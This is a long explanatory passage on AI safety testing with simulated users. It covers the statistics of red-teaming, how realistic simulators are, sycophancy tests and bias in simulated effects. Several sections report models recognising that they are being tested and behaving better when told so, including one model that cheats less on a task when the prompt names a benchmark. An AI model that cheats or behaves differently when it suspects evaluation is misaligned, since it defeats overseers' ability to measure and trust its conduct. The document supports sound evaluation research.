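The share of attacks that succeed is much harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that this share depends on who the attackers are, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the assistant can use. It also warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low.

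Kaur calculates how strong the evidence is when a test finds no failures. Suppose an assistant gives no harmful reply to 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, and the tester wants to know whether its failure rate on such prompts is 1% or 0.5%. This result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. The same test can therefore be informative about a common failure but nearly useless for a rare one.

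Cleverer attackers can improve on this, but only if their results distinguish safe assistants from unsafe ones. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe assistants and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the assistant is safe go up ninefold. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both, its failure would leave those odds unchanged.

These calculations concern failure rates on the tester's own prompts. Estimating the rates for real users also requires knowing how often they send similar prompts, which red-teaming doesn't measure. An assistant may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested, and then a test that finds no failures is even weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

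### Language models as psychiatric patients

Safety testers were already using language models as simulated users when Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues proposed them, in June 2026, as experimental systems for studying mental disorder. TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026) describes their experiment, in which six models received text prompts designed to induce seven states, including anxiety, sadness and stress, and rated each state on a scale. Mindfulness instructions, such as a breathing exercise, then lowered the ratings. The researchers also found that the models completed sentences more negatively after the sadness prompt, a bias known from depressed people.

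Wekenborg defends the idea by comparing it to animal research in a Nautilus interview, *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* (2026). Researchers can knock out a mouse's gene and see something a little like a personality disorder. They can then study that one aspect and how treatment affects it, though nobody would say the mouse has the disorder. Wekenborg imagines regulators one day requiring a new therapy to work on language models before anyone tries it on people. Wekenborg also suggests using the models to simulate difficult messages to health apps, which is the role of a simulated user in safety testing.

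Wekenborg accepts that the model may recognise the experiment and play along. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*, neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea adds that the team measured the negative bias in only one model, and that sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels after the exercise.

Schulz and Scheuber build their criteria around that objection. Their subject is machines as models of mental illness, and they ask when a state induced in a machine corresponds to a particular process in people. They set three criteria:

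- The cause criterion requires that the machine's history changed it. Researchers compare the machine with an identical copy that did not go through that history.
- The alternatives criterion requires ruling out explanations that involve no process shared with people. For a language model the main one is extrapolation, meaning that the model has read how people answer questionnaires after a trauma and continues the text accordingly.
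- The correspondence criterion requires results that fit one theory of the human process and conflict with its rivals, as the experiment on rats' prefrontal cortex did for helplessness.

To test for extrapolation, Schulz and Scheuber show the same text to models from other developers and ask them to forecast what a person who had read it would score. If the forecasts match the result in direction and rough size, the experiment cannot distinguish an induced state from a continuation of familiar text. A match does not prove that the state is absent, since a model that had it would give the same answers. When training rather than a prompt produced the state, there is no text to show a forecaster, so they propose a "told copy", an untrained copy of the model that only reads a description of the training.

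Schulz and Scheuber tried the forecast on a 2025 study in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 an anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose after stories of accidents and ambushes, then fell part of the way back after relaxation texts. Three models from other developers, none of which reported knowing the study, predicted the size of both changes. Schulz and Scheuber also found a problem in Wekenborg's data. The mindfulness text lowered models' ratings by more than half even when nobody had induced any state in them.

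Schulz and Scheuber then applied the criteria to 43 published studies. Eleven met the cause criterion in full and 25 in part. No study of a machine trained on text had used a test to rule out extrapolation, and in 13 studies the data favoured some alternative explanation. Three studies compared rival theories of a human condition, but all three comparisons were inconclusive. Two language models rated the studies and agreed on how to classify 41 of the 43, but no human coder has checked their ratings. Schulz and Scheuber have run the forecast on only one published result, so its error rate is unknown.

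### What carries over to simulated users

Most safety testers want to know what real users would do and make no claim about mental states. Schulz and Scheuber exclude predictions of behavior from their criteria because researchers can check them directly against people. For the same reason, they think a therapy trial on a language model is best read as a forecast of how patients would respond. A safety test with simulated users is also a forecast, so the simulator doesn't have to be anxious to help test how an assistant treats anxious people.

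Simulated users work by extrapolating from text, which is not in itself a reason to reject them. But a tester can still use the forecast test to find out where the information in a simulation comes from. If other models are given Ruth's persona and the assistant's reply, and all predict that she will give in, then her giving in adds nothing to what those models already predicted about people, and the new information is the assistant's reply. If the forecasts disagree with each other or with what Ruth does, the tester has good reason to look for real patients.

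The cause criterion is useful almost unchanged. Suppose a simulated user with mild delusions grows more convinced of them over 20 messages. The assistant may have reinforced the delusions, or the simulator may have made them worse whatever the assistant said, because delusions in stories tend to get worse. Running the same persona against an assistant that gives only bland replies would show how much of the change the tested assistant caused.

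Correspondence matters when testers want to use a simulator on assistants for which they have no human data. Ruth may give in because she hopes to hear that stopping is safe, or because the underlying model is agreeable. A tester can help distinguish these explanations by having the assistant argue the opposite. If Ruth accepts "a week off is dangerous" as readily as "a week off is fine", agreeableness is the better explanation. An agreeable simulator might match real patients on this year's assistants and then fail on one that argues differently. A simulator deserves more trust if it has matched people on many different assistants, even if nobody can explain why it works, but those assistants have to include changes like the one being tested.

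### Where the analogy fails

Unlike a rat, which shares much of a patient's biology, a simulator shares none. Schulz and Scheuber conclude that species, biological markers and response to drugs have no equivalent in a machine, so the only remaining criteria are what an event signifies, how the machine processes it and how the machine responds to interventions. A simulator can portray a user who is drunk, sleepless or in withdrawal only in ways that people have written about, and people never write down much of what happens to them in those states.

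The simulator has also been trained on descriptions of the behaviour it is supposed to show. A rat that fails to escape a shock did not learn to do so from descriptions of depression, so its resemblance to a depressed patient is at least informative. A language model has learned from patients' posts and psychiatric textbooks, so it would be surprising if the patients it simulates did not sound right. Face validity is therefore even weaker evidence for a simulated user than for a rat. The same training may well help the simulator predict how people behave, but only a comparison with real people can show how much.

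Unlike a rat and the drug tested on it, a simulator and the assistant it tests may come from the same company and have learned from much of the same text. Sometimes the judge model has too. Suppose teenagers have a new phrase for self-harm that none of these models has learned. The simulated teenager never uses it, so the assistant never has to recognise it, and the judge model finds no fault with the transcript. A simulator may also suit an assistant from its own model family better than a competitor's, which would distort a comparison between the two.

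Using a simulator from another developer should help, but only partly. The six models in Zerhoudi's survey experiment came from four families and still shared more than half of their error. Several simulators may therefore agree and all be wrong. Reynolds makes the same point about any evidence from models with a common lineage.

Safety testers are better placed than psychiatrists in two respects, though. An animal experiment measures what happens to the animal, which is only a stand-in for the patient, whereas many safety tests measure what the real assistant says. To support a claim about the assistant's conduct, the simulated user only has to send the kinds of messages that real users would send, including after a bad reply, and doesn't have to suffer the consequences as they would.

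Testers can also check their stand-ins sooner than drug researchers, who have to wait for human trials. A company whose assistant is already in use could compare simulated conversations with real ones within days, if it can do so without violating users' privacy. But the company could not tell from the conversations alone which patients stopped taking their tablets.

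## Do simulated users talk and act like real ones?

Face validity is the easiest of the three standards to check, because researchers can compare simulated conversations with real ones and count the differences. Simulated users are usually wordier, politer and more patient than real ones. An assistant tested only with such users may look better than it is, and may also detect that they aren't real.

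### Customers who are too easy to help

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares real and simulated users on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people in the United States play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The assistant was always GPT-5.2, so differences in the results come mainly from the customers.

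In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and when it asked about the order, the participant wasn't sure. The simulated customer, played by GPT-4o, answered in full sentences, and later thanked the assistant and confirmed the item, order number and refund method in one message. The simulated conversation took three turns and the human one took eight.

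The same differences appear across the whole set. Of the messages people wrote, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. About 15% of people's messages contained a polite word such as "please" or "sorry", compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. When something went wrong, people wrote things like "This is ridiculous", while simulated customers tended to stop pursuing the problem and suggest something else.

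To compare the simulators, the researchers built the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores out of 100. Four of them cover behaviour: style, how much information the user gives at once, how the user asks questions and expresses doubt, and how the user reacts to errors. Each of these four averages several simple measures, such as the share of polite messages. If M is the simulator's figure on one measure and H is the human figure, the score for that measure is

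100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Equal figures score 100. GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages.

The fifth score measures how much the assistant's success differs between simulated and human customers. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, measured the gap at each level, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. The sixth score measures how closely a model's ratings of the conversations match people's ratings.

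The human groups scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Newer and more capable models were often no better at simulating customers. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

Easier customers made the assistant look better. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, a higher share with most of the general-purpose simulators, and 77.8% with the easiest simulator.

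Language models also judged the conversations more generously than people did. The researchers looked closely at GPT-5.1, which rated the assistant's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale and its overall performance higher by 18%. However, it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded. The benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one, couldn't replace human judgments either, since human customers considered 71% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes.

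The index is a rough measure of resemblance. Two of its six parts cover results and ratings, so good scores on those can partly offset unrealistic messages. The behaviour scores rely on word lists and text patterns, and the score for reactions to errors counts frustrated language anywhere in a conversation, even when the assistant hasn't just made a mistake. The human customers were also acting, and someone whose air purifier had really broken might be more stubborn than a participant pretending that theirs had.

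### People with their own reasons for chatting

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* avoids the problem of acting by starting from about 1,000 conversations that people had with chatbots for their own purposes. The conversations cover 16 areas, from cybersecurity to mental health, and in each conversation the user sent at least four messages about a single task. A language model summarised each user's goal, and seven simulators then pursued the same goals with a chatbot. Six of the simulators were ordinary assistants told to play a user. The researchers made two from each of three models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3), one with a generic persona and one with a persona written for the task.

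Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulators also praised the chatbot more and revealed more about their supposed relationships, past and plans. The tailored personas made them reveal even more with all three models, probably because the simulator treated each detail in the persona as something to mention. If a tester writes a long biography for Ruth, the patient who wants to stop her tablets, the simulator may therefore recite it.

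Some simulators also asked for different kinds of help than real users did. Real job applicants mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, such as a CV, while GPT-4o-mini's simulated applicants often asked how to improve one. A safety test using those simulated applicants would mostly examine the chatbot's advice, though real applicants would rely on its drafts.

In an earlier study, *Real or Robotic?* (2024), Ivey, Kumar and colleagues tried to match individual people. They gave nine language models a user's first message from a real conversation and the chatbot's answer, and asked them to write the user's next message. They tried 46 sets of instructions on 2,000 English conversations, and the results matched the real messages poorly when compared on 21 measures of vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style.

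However, 12 people who tried the same task did no better than the models on vocabulary, meaning or style, though they did better on grammar. Nobody can reliably guess what a stranger will type next, so failing at this is weak evidence that a simulator is unrealistic. Consistent errors over many conversations are better evidence. In a larger sample of 100,000, the models came closest to people who wrote like them: politely, at length and with few typing errors. They did worse with people who wrote rudely or carelessly, and safety testers need to cover those users too.

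### Knowing when to leave

Real users also lose interest. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) points out that a participant told to book a flight never decides against the trip, so role-play cannot show whether simulated users give up when real ones would. Chen instead used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents who were using a Chinese matchmaking service to find partners for their adult children. The parent paid in 793 of them.

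At three points in a conversation, Chen gave the simulator everything said so far and compared its next message with the one the parent had sent. In one case, the simulator asked "How much?" where the parent had written "Busy". A language model rated both messages on a five-step scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4). Over 374 conversations, the simulator's messages scored higher than the real ones, on average by 0.40 for parents who never paid and by 0.09 for parents who did. Parents who never paid resisted in 25% of the messages compared, while the simulator resisted in 14% when playing them.

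The size of the error depended on what the sales agent had just done. After a sales pitch, 45% of real messages and 75% of simulated ones showed the parent considering a purchase. After a neutral question, the shares were almost equal, at 3.5% and 4.7%. A bias like this would distort a comparison between a pushy assistant and a gentle one, because it would inflate the pushy one's results more.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or unresponsive. Its error when playing non-buyers fell to 0.10 of a step, but it became too reluctant when playing buyers, by 0.19 of a step. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested without learning which users should be uninterested.

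That conclusion is too strong. Parents count as non-buyers partly because they refused, and nobody could fully predict a refusal from the conversation so far. Even a simulator with the right mix of replies for each conversation would therefore seem too keen compared with parents who later refused, and too reluctant compared with those who later paid. Chen's revised simulator shows this pattern. When the two groups are weighted by their real shares of the customers, its average error is only about 0.02 of a step. The original simulator was too keen by about 0.3 of a step with the same weighting, and grouping parents by their later decisions does not explain that error. The simple instruction may therefore have helped more than Chen allows, although the revised simulator could still have errors that the average does not show.

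Chen's comparisons also don't cover users who stop replying, because each one uses a moment when the parent did write back. Ivey and colleagues let their simulators end the conversation, but the simulators carried on in 87% to 99% of cases. All nine models did worse than random guessing at predicting which conversations would end, while people did better. The scoring method gives no credit for correctly carrying on, which lowers the scores of simulators that seldom stop, but the models also stopped about as often whether or not the real person had left. In a safety test, a simulated user who stays too long gives the assistant extra chances both to give bad advice and to correct it.

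### Can instructions or training fix it?

The obvious remedy is to describe these faults to the simulator and tell it to avoid them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tested this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using a prompt that asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% seen in real users. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and frustration did not increase. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The result shows that correcting one habit can make another worse, although a better prompt might avoid this, since only one was tested on 50 tasks.

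Another remedy is to train a model on what users write. UserLM was trained to produce the user's side of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats with ChatGPT models. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, it was closer to real users on most measures than the assistants prompted to play users. Its feedback to the chatbot differed from real users' by 7, compared with 25 to 45 for the prompted assistants, on a scale where 0 means identical.

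Two features of the study favoured UserLM, though. Some of the real conversations came from WildChat, so UserLM may have learned from them, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers also followed the UserLM developers' advice to reject any message shorter than three words or longer than 25, which would make any simulator's messages less wordy. Even so, UserLM used a much narrower vocabulary than real users and was worse than some prompted models at matching the length of real conversations. Its simulated job applicants didn't mention the former clients and colleagues that real applicants brought up.

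On τ-bench, where the user has to follow detailed instructions, UserLM scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below 21 of the 27 general-purpose models. It put nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details into each message as real people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Three other models trained specifically to simulate users or sound human scored 67.2, 59.8 and 46.9. The assistant succeeded less often with all four than with real people, but the researchers attribute this to the simulators' trouble following their instructions, so a lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean a simulator is realistic.

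Training on real messages therefore seems to help a model imitate people chatting about everyday tasks, but not yet to play an assigned person with a particular problem, which most safety tests require. UserLM is small, with about eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a larger model might do both.

### A simulated programmer that passed for real

One simulator has done well in a direct test of realism. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made 109 programming tasks out of 11,260 recorded sessions of people working with AI coding assistants. For each task, its simulator receives an analysis of the original session, including what the programmer wanted and what prompted each follow-up message. After each turn by the new assistant, the simulator stays silent by default but can send a message.

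Four annotators compared pairs of sessions, one with a real programmer and one with a simulated one, and judged which was real. They mistook the simulated programmer for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, where guessing would give 50%. The margin of error runs from 40.5% to 51.6%, so the annotators may have done slightly better than guessing or no better.

This result is better than the customer-service studies would suggest, probably largely because of the simulator's design. The simulator works from the record of a real person who did the same task, and it sends a message only when there is a reason to. A tester who invents a persona has no such record. Programmers' messages to a coding assistant may also be easier to imitate than messages from someone in distress.

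Passing the test is weak evidence of validity. A score near 50% can mean that the simulated users are realistic or that the annotators are bad at spotting fakes. Including a deliberately poor simulator would have helped to show which. The annotators also judge sessions one pair at a time, so they may not notice if every simulated teenager writes like the same articulate 15-year-old. Each conversation could look realistic even though the set as a whole is not.

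A simulated user can also sound right but ask for the wrong things. Wu and colleagues checked how many of the original programmer's requests their simulator passed on, and its average score was 0.71 to 0.74 out of 1, depending on the coding assistant. The simulated programmers had therefore left out or changed a good part of the job, even though annotators could hardly tell their sessions from real ones. Zerhoudi's search simulators, whose realism was almost unrelated to their usefulness, also give reason to doubt that a realistic user will respond correctly to a change in the assistant.

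### When the assistant suspects a test

In red-teaming, the realism of simulated users matters a great deal when the assistant replies safely. If the assistant behaved well only because it recognised a test, a real person who makes the same request in ordinary words may still get the harmful reply. Realism matters less when the assistant replies harmfully, because one harmful reply counts as a finding whoever prompted it.

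Some current models recognise that they may be in a test. For example, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) that DeepSeek's V4 Pro described one scenario as probably fictional while reasoning about it. Within a few months, Chinese models in general went from showing almost no such awareness to showing nearly as much as American ones.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behavior, so testers also need to check whether it does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on a task that models could complete by cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The experiment covers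 one task and peralice calls the work tentative, but it suggests that at least one current model behaves better when told it is being tested.

These results do not isolate how much simulated users contribute to a model's suspicion that it is being tested. A model may also suspect a test because the scenario is far-fetched, the files look artificial or the temptation to cheat is too obvious. In peralice's experiment, the model was told in the prompt that it was being tested. Simulated users' writing style is one possible clue. On the 50 τ-bench tasks, customers simulated by GPT-5-mini used a long dash in 59% of their messages before the researchers changed GPT-5-mini's instructions, compared with 1.7% for real people. An assistant could notice this difference, but the figure does not show that any assistant has.

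A tester could measure the simulated user's contribution by keeping the scenario and request the same and changing only who writes the messages. If the assistant mentions a test more often with the simulator's wording than with a real person's, and also behaves better, the simulated user is at least partly responsible. Counting mentions alone would not be enough. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the British government body's pre-release tests of models, reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A model that writes nothing about a test may therefore still have recognised one.

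### Testing on real conversations

Using real conversations removes the clues that a simulator's style can give that a conversation is a test. In OpenAI's method, a new model writes the next reply in a conversation that a real user had with an older model. The earlier replies still come from the older model, which may leave other clues and can also distort the estimated rates of bad behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a separate check for that distortion.

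It also shows that using real conversations is not enough if a tester picks them badly. The researchers tried to predict how often a new model would produce several kinds of forbidden content once it was in use. In six of nine categories, recent conversations gave better estimates than real conversations chosen for their difficulty. They gave better estimates in all four categories where the true rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, but in only two of the five where it had changed less. This is partly because estimating from recent conversations has a small bias, which matters more when the rate changes little.

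Outside researchers rarely have this option, because companies keep users' conversations private. They can use WildChat, but most of its conversations are with GPT-3.5, an outdated model, and its users are not a cross-section of the public. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that users picked at random from WildChat were not necessarily more varied than recent sets of synthetic users, partly because so many of them talk only about programming. By filtering the users and selecting for variety, the researchers obtained 5,000 real users who were more diverse than any synthetic set they examined. Such a selection is good for finding failures that a random sample would miss, but it can't show how common those failures are.

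## Does a realistic simulated user react as real people do?

A simulated user can write just like a real person and still not help us choose between two assistants, because that choice depends on how people respond to the difference between them. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Zonghan Li and Feng Ji used survey answers rather than conversations to test whether realistic simulations also respond as real people do.

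The main data come from an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Each person received either no intervention or one of 11 meant to change how people think and act about climate change. One intervention reported how many climate scientists agree, and another had people write a letter to a future generation. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and could do a task to have up to eight trees planted.

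Li and Ji gave three small language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) a profile of each participant, with details such as age, country, politics and household appliances. If the participant had received an intervention, they also gave the models its text. Each model then predicted the participant's answers. For comparison, Li and Ji also predicted these answers with two regressions, simple statistical formulas fitted to real answers.

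On a scale of 0 to 100, the language models' predictions of people's answers were off by 24 to 26 points and the regressions' by 23 to 24. The models' average error was only 1.07 times as large. But when Li and Ji compared the effects of the interventions, the models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by about 4, a ratio of 2.10. Part of this gap may exist because the regressions were trained on data from real participants.

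Across countries, GPT-4o-mini's error in imitating answers had a correlation of only 0.10 with its error in estimating effects, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Three of the ten countries where it imitated answers best were also among the ten where it estimated effects best, and chance alone would give one or two. The true correlation may be somewhat higher than 0.10, because each country averaged only about 80 participants per intervention. Samples that small leave the real effects uncertain, which makes any correlation look weaker.

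The results for the prompts are harder to attribute to chance. Li and Ji chose among prompts as a developer without experimental results would have to, by checking how closely the simulated answers matched those of people who had received no intervention. The best prompt by that standard showed the simulator how six similar people had answered, but it increased the errors in predicted effects in eight of nine cases (three models, each predicting three outcomes). For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of tree planting, the error rose from 8 points to 44. Another prompt, which asked the model to work out the person's values and sense of duty before answering, reduced the errors in predicted effects in eight of nine cases. It did not consistently make the answers more realistic, so a developer who selected for realism would not have chosen it.

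Two further experiments, one in 12 countries and one in 27, also showed no consistent relation between how realistic the simulated users were and how accurate the simulated effects were. All three experiments were about climate change, and larger models might do better.

### From belief to action

One fault was that the simulated participants' actions correlated too strongly with their beliefs. Among the real participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and planting trees was only 0.11. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants it was 0.39, and with the prompt about values it was 0.75. The model predicted beliefs and actions in separate runs, so it wasn't just matching an answer it had already given.

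Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to argue for the opposite. Simulated beliefs and policy support generally moved with the new argument, but simulated tree planting showed no consistent change. The models' responses apparently reflected the direction of an argument but not whether it would lead people to act.

Telling the model that behaviour usually changes less and more slowly than attitudes did not solve the problem. Its estimates of the effect on tree planting improved for one intervention, hardly changed for a second and got much worse for a third. The tight link can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt about values produced both the tightest link and the smallest overall errors in effects.

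This fault matters when a safety test infers actions from what simulated users say. Suppose a new version of an assistant convinces fewer people that they can stop their blood-pressure tablets. Simulated patients like Ruth would probably then report stopping less often, because in the simulation the action follows from the belief. Real patients may keep taking tablets they think are unnecessary out of habit, or stop taking tablets they believe in because of the side effects, and the new version might not change either behaviour.

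### Arguing with the assistant

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, also studied whether simulated users argue back as real people do, using real ChatGPT conversations from a larger release of WildChat. Huang selected moments when a user had stated a position and the assistant had then clearly challenged or endorsed it. Given the conversation up to that point, the simulator wrote the user's next message, and Huang compared it with the real user's message. A judge model labeled a message as pushback if the user doubted or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own position.

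In 1,777 conversations, real users pushed back 20.5% of the time when the assistant challenged them and 8.2% of the time when it agreed with them. Huang's main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back more often than real users did, and at the same rate (27.1%) whether the assistant challenged it or agreed with it.

Luna's objections depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. After challenges, Luna pushed back 21% of the time when a judge model considered the assistant correct and 49% when the judge considered it incorrect. After endorsements, the figures were 16% and 58%. Real users' rates changed much less, from 19% to 24% after challenges and from 7% to 12% after endorsements.

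In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, because to an outside observer the fall takes forever and the black hole evaporates first. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees anything cross the horizon. The real user repeated the argument. Luna, playing the same user, replied that the infinite fall time is an artefact of the coordinate system, so the argument fails.

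Other simulators came closer to real users:

| Who wrote the reply | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 points |

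Claude Sonnet and Opus push back far more often than real people do, but they distinguish a challenge from an endorsement roughly as well as people do, and much better than Luna does. Huang ran the Claude simulators on only 200 conversations, so their results are less certain than Luna's. Haiku came closest to the real level of pushback, but the sample is too small to tell whether it distinguishes challenges from endorsements more like people or more like Luna.

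The result for Luna depends heavily on labels that language models assigned. After 21% of challenges, Luna said that the assistant had misread it ("I meant ..."), compared with 6% for real users. The judge did not count these replies as pushback, but in a sample of 40, about half repeated the same request in other words. Counting half of them as pushback would shrink the gap in pushback between Luna and real users from 12 points to about 5, and counting all of them would remove it.

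A model in Luna's own family labelled the challenges as correct or incorrect, so the labels partly reflect that family's judgments. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 150 of the challenges, real users also pushed back about twice as often against incorrect challenges as against correct ones (27% compared with 14%), much like Luna (50% compared with 25%). Luna differs more clearly from real users after endorsements, when it disputes claims it is supposed to hold. Claude read 20 such conversations and found that Luna had corrected the user's own claim in ten of them, while no real user had.

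No one assigned challenges and endorsements at random, either. They came up in different conversations on different topics, and Huang found them by different methods. In the largest batch found by a single method, the gap was 8 points instead of 12.

Showing Luna real users' replies from similar situations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to the real one, but it still objected to challenges and endorsements about equally. Similarly, the prompt that Li and Ji selected for realism made simulated people more like real ones but didn't make them react correctly either.

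### What this does to tests of sycophancy

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers can test for it by having a simulated user disagree with the assistant and checking whether the assistant gives in. If the simulator determines when the user disagrees, its bias toward correct answers distorts the result.

Suppose an assistant challenges users 200 times and is right half the time. At the rates Huang measured, Luna would object about 21 times when the assistant was right and 49 times when it was wrong, so giving in would be the correct response to 70% of its objections. Real users would object about 43 times, and giving in would be correct for 24 of those objections, or about 56%. An assistant that always gave in would therefore look more sensible with Luna than with real users.

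Flattery causes a different problem. If the assistant tells Ruth that a week without her tablets is fine, a real patient who hoped to hear this may be relieved. A simulator like Luna may instead reply that stopping suddenly is dangerous. This gives the assistant a chance to correct itself, so it may pass a test that it would have failed with the patient. An agreeable simulator has the opposite fault of accepting any reply. Since the simulators in Huang's study differed so much, a tester would have to measure which fault a particular one has.

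A tester can script the objections so that the simulated user disputes right and wrong answers equally often. This removes the distortion from the test of whether the assistant gives in, but the test still cannot measure how often real users would raise such objections.

### Simulated users who know too much

Huang compares Luna to an expert who checks facts, and suggests that it has the "curse of knowledge", which is difficulty acting as if you don't know something you do. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, measured a similar problem in school reading tests, where right and wrong answers are easy to count.

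One study used 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. It tested six language models on the same kinds of questions, in the role of a typical pupil of ten or eleven, and the prompt included a warning that the pupil might not always be right. In the half of the data used for comparison, real pupils answered 68.7% of questions correctly. The simulated pupils answered between 95.6% and 98.5% correctly.

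The simulated pupils' scores also varied too little. Nearly all of them scored close to the top, while some real pupils did well and others badly. A program that picked answers at random got only 38% right, yet its spread of scores was closer to the real one than any language model's. Newer and more capable models resembled real pupils less than older or smaller ones from the same developer did. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% and GPT-4o-mini 95.8%.

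Balog and Bakken restricted the information available to a model simulating pupils. The model first extracts a limited number of statements from the text, to imitate a child's working memory, and then answers using only those statements. With several models, this brought the simulated pupils closer to real ones, presumably because the model actually lacked the information and no longer had to simulate not having it.

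Huang tried a simpler approach, instructing Luna to use only what the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Luna then distinguished challenges from endorsements about as much as real users did, but it still disputed 52% of the challenges that the judge considered wrong, compared with 54% before. The instruction named the reaction Huang was measuring, so the improvement may show only that Luna can follow instructions.

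A reading test is very different from a conversation about medicine, but the same fault could make an assistant's warnings look more effective than they are. The assistant first told Ruth that some people do come off these tablets with a doctor's supervision. That reply is safe only if she takes in the part about supervision. A simulator will nearly always take it in, but a worried patient may stop reading after the hopeful part.

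### A different person for each assistant

A simulator can get every individual reaction right and still give a wrong estimate of the assistant's effect if the assistant's words change who is being simulated. Lin and colleagues trace this user drift to the simulator's training text, where certain kinds of people tend to have certain kinds of conversations.

In a randomised trial, the mix of people is the same for both versions of an assistant. If there are several types of patient, the share whom version A misleads is

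Σ P(type) × P(misled | type, A)

where Σ means adding up over all the types. In a simulation the mix can depend on the version, so the share becomes

Σ P(type | A) × P(misled | type, A)

Take an invented case in which Ruth's persona doesn't say whether she used to be a nurse. Half of the real patients like her did. Former nurses accept bad advice 5% of the time and the others 25%, whichever version they talk to, so each version misleads 15% of real patients. But version A uses medical terms, and the simulator therefore turns 80% of its Ruths into former nurses. Version B uses plain words, and only 20% become former nurses. The simulated shares are

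- version A: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%
- version B: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 25% = 21%

Version A now looks much safer, although the two versions are equally bad. Nobody could tell this from the transcripts, because each simulated patient behaves exactly as a real patient of her type would.

Lin and colleagues think drift naturally results from a model's skill at inferring what it hasn't been told. In their test with conversations about films, the two smallest and oldest models hardly drifted. If that pattern held generally, simulators that portrayed people more coherently would also be worse for comparing assistants. But one of those two models, Gemma 3 4B, drifted the most in the survey test, so the evidence is mixed.

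Their remedy is to ask the simulated user for the missing detail under both versions, pick one answer at random, and write it into the persona for both. In the example, half of the Ruths would then be former nurses under either version, and both shares would be 15%. This works only for details the tester thinks to ask about.

### How a correlation of 0.85 can hide large errors

There is also good evidence that language models can predict people's reactions. Miller (2025) reports in *Social Science Moves In Silico* that Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to 476 treatments from earlier randomised experiments. A treatment might be a short text about vaccines, followed by questions about the reader's opinion. In online survey experiments, the simulated effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured ones and were as accurate as experts'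 predictions. GPT-4 did equally well on studies published after it was trained, so its accuracy can't simply come from having seen the results in training.

Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 nevertheless estimated the effects at about twice their real size. A high correlation allows this because it measures only how closely the predicted and real effects follow a rising straight line. If four messages really change opinion by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and a simulation predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though every prediction is double the real effect. Testers could halve the predictions if the exaggeration were always the same, but they would need results from real people to know whether the same factor applied to a new kind of message or harm.

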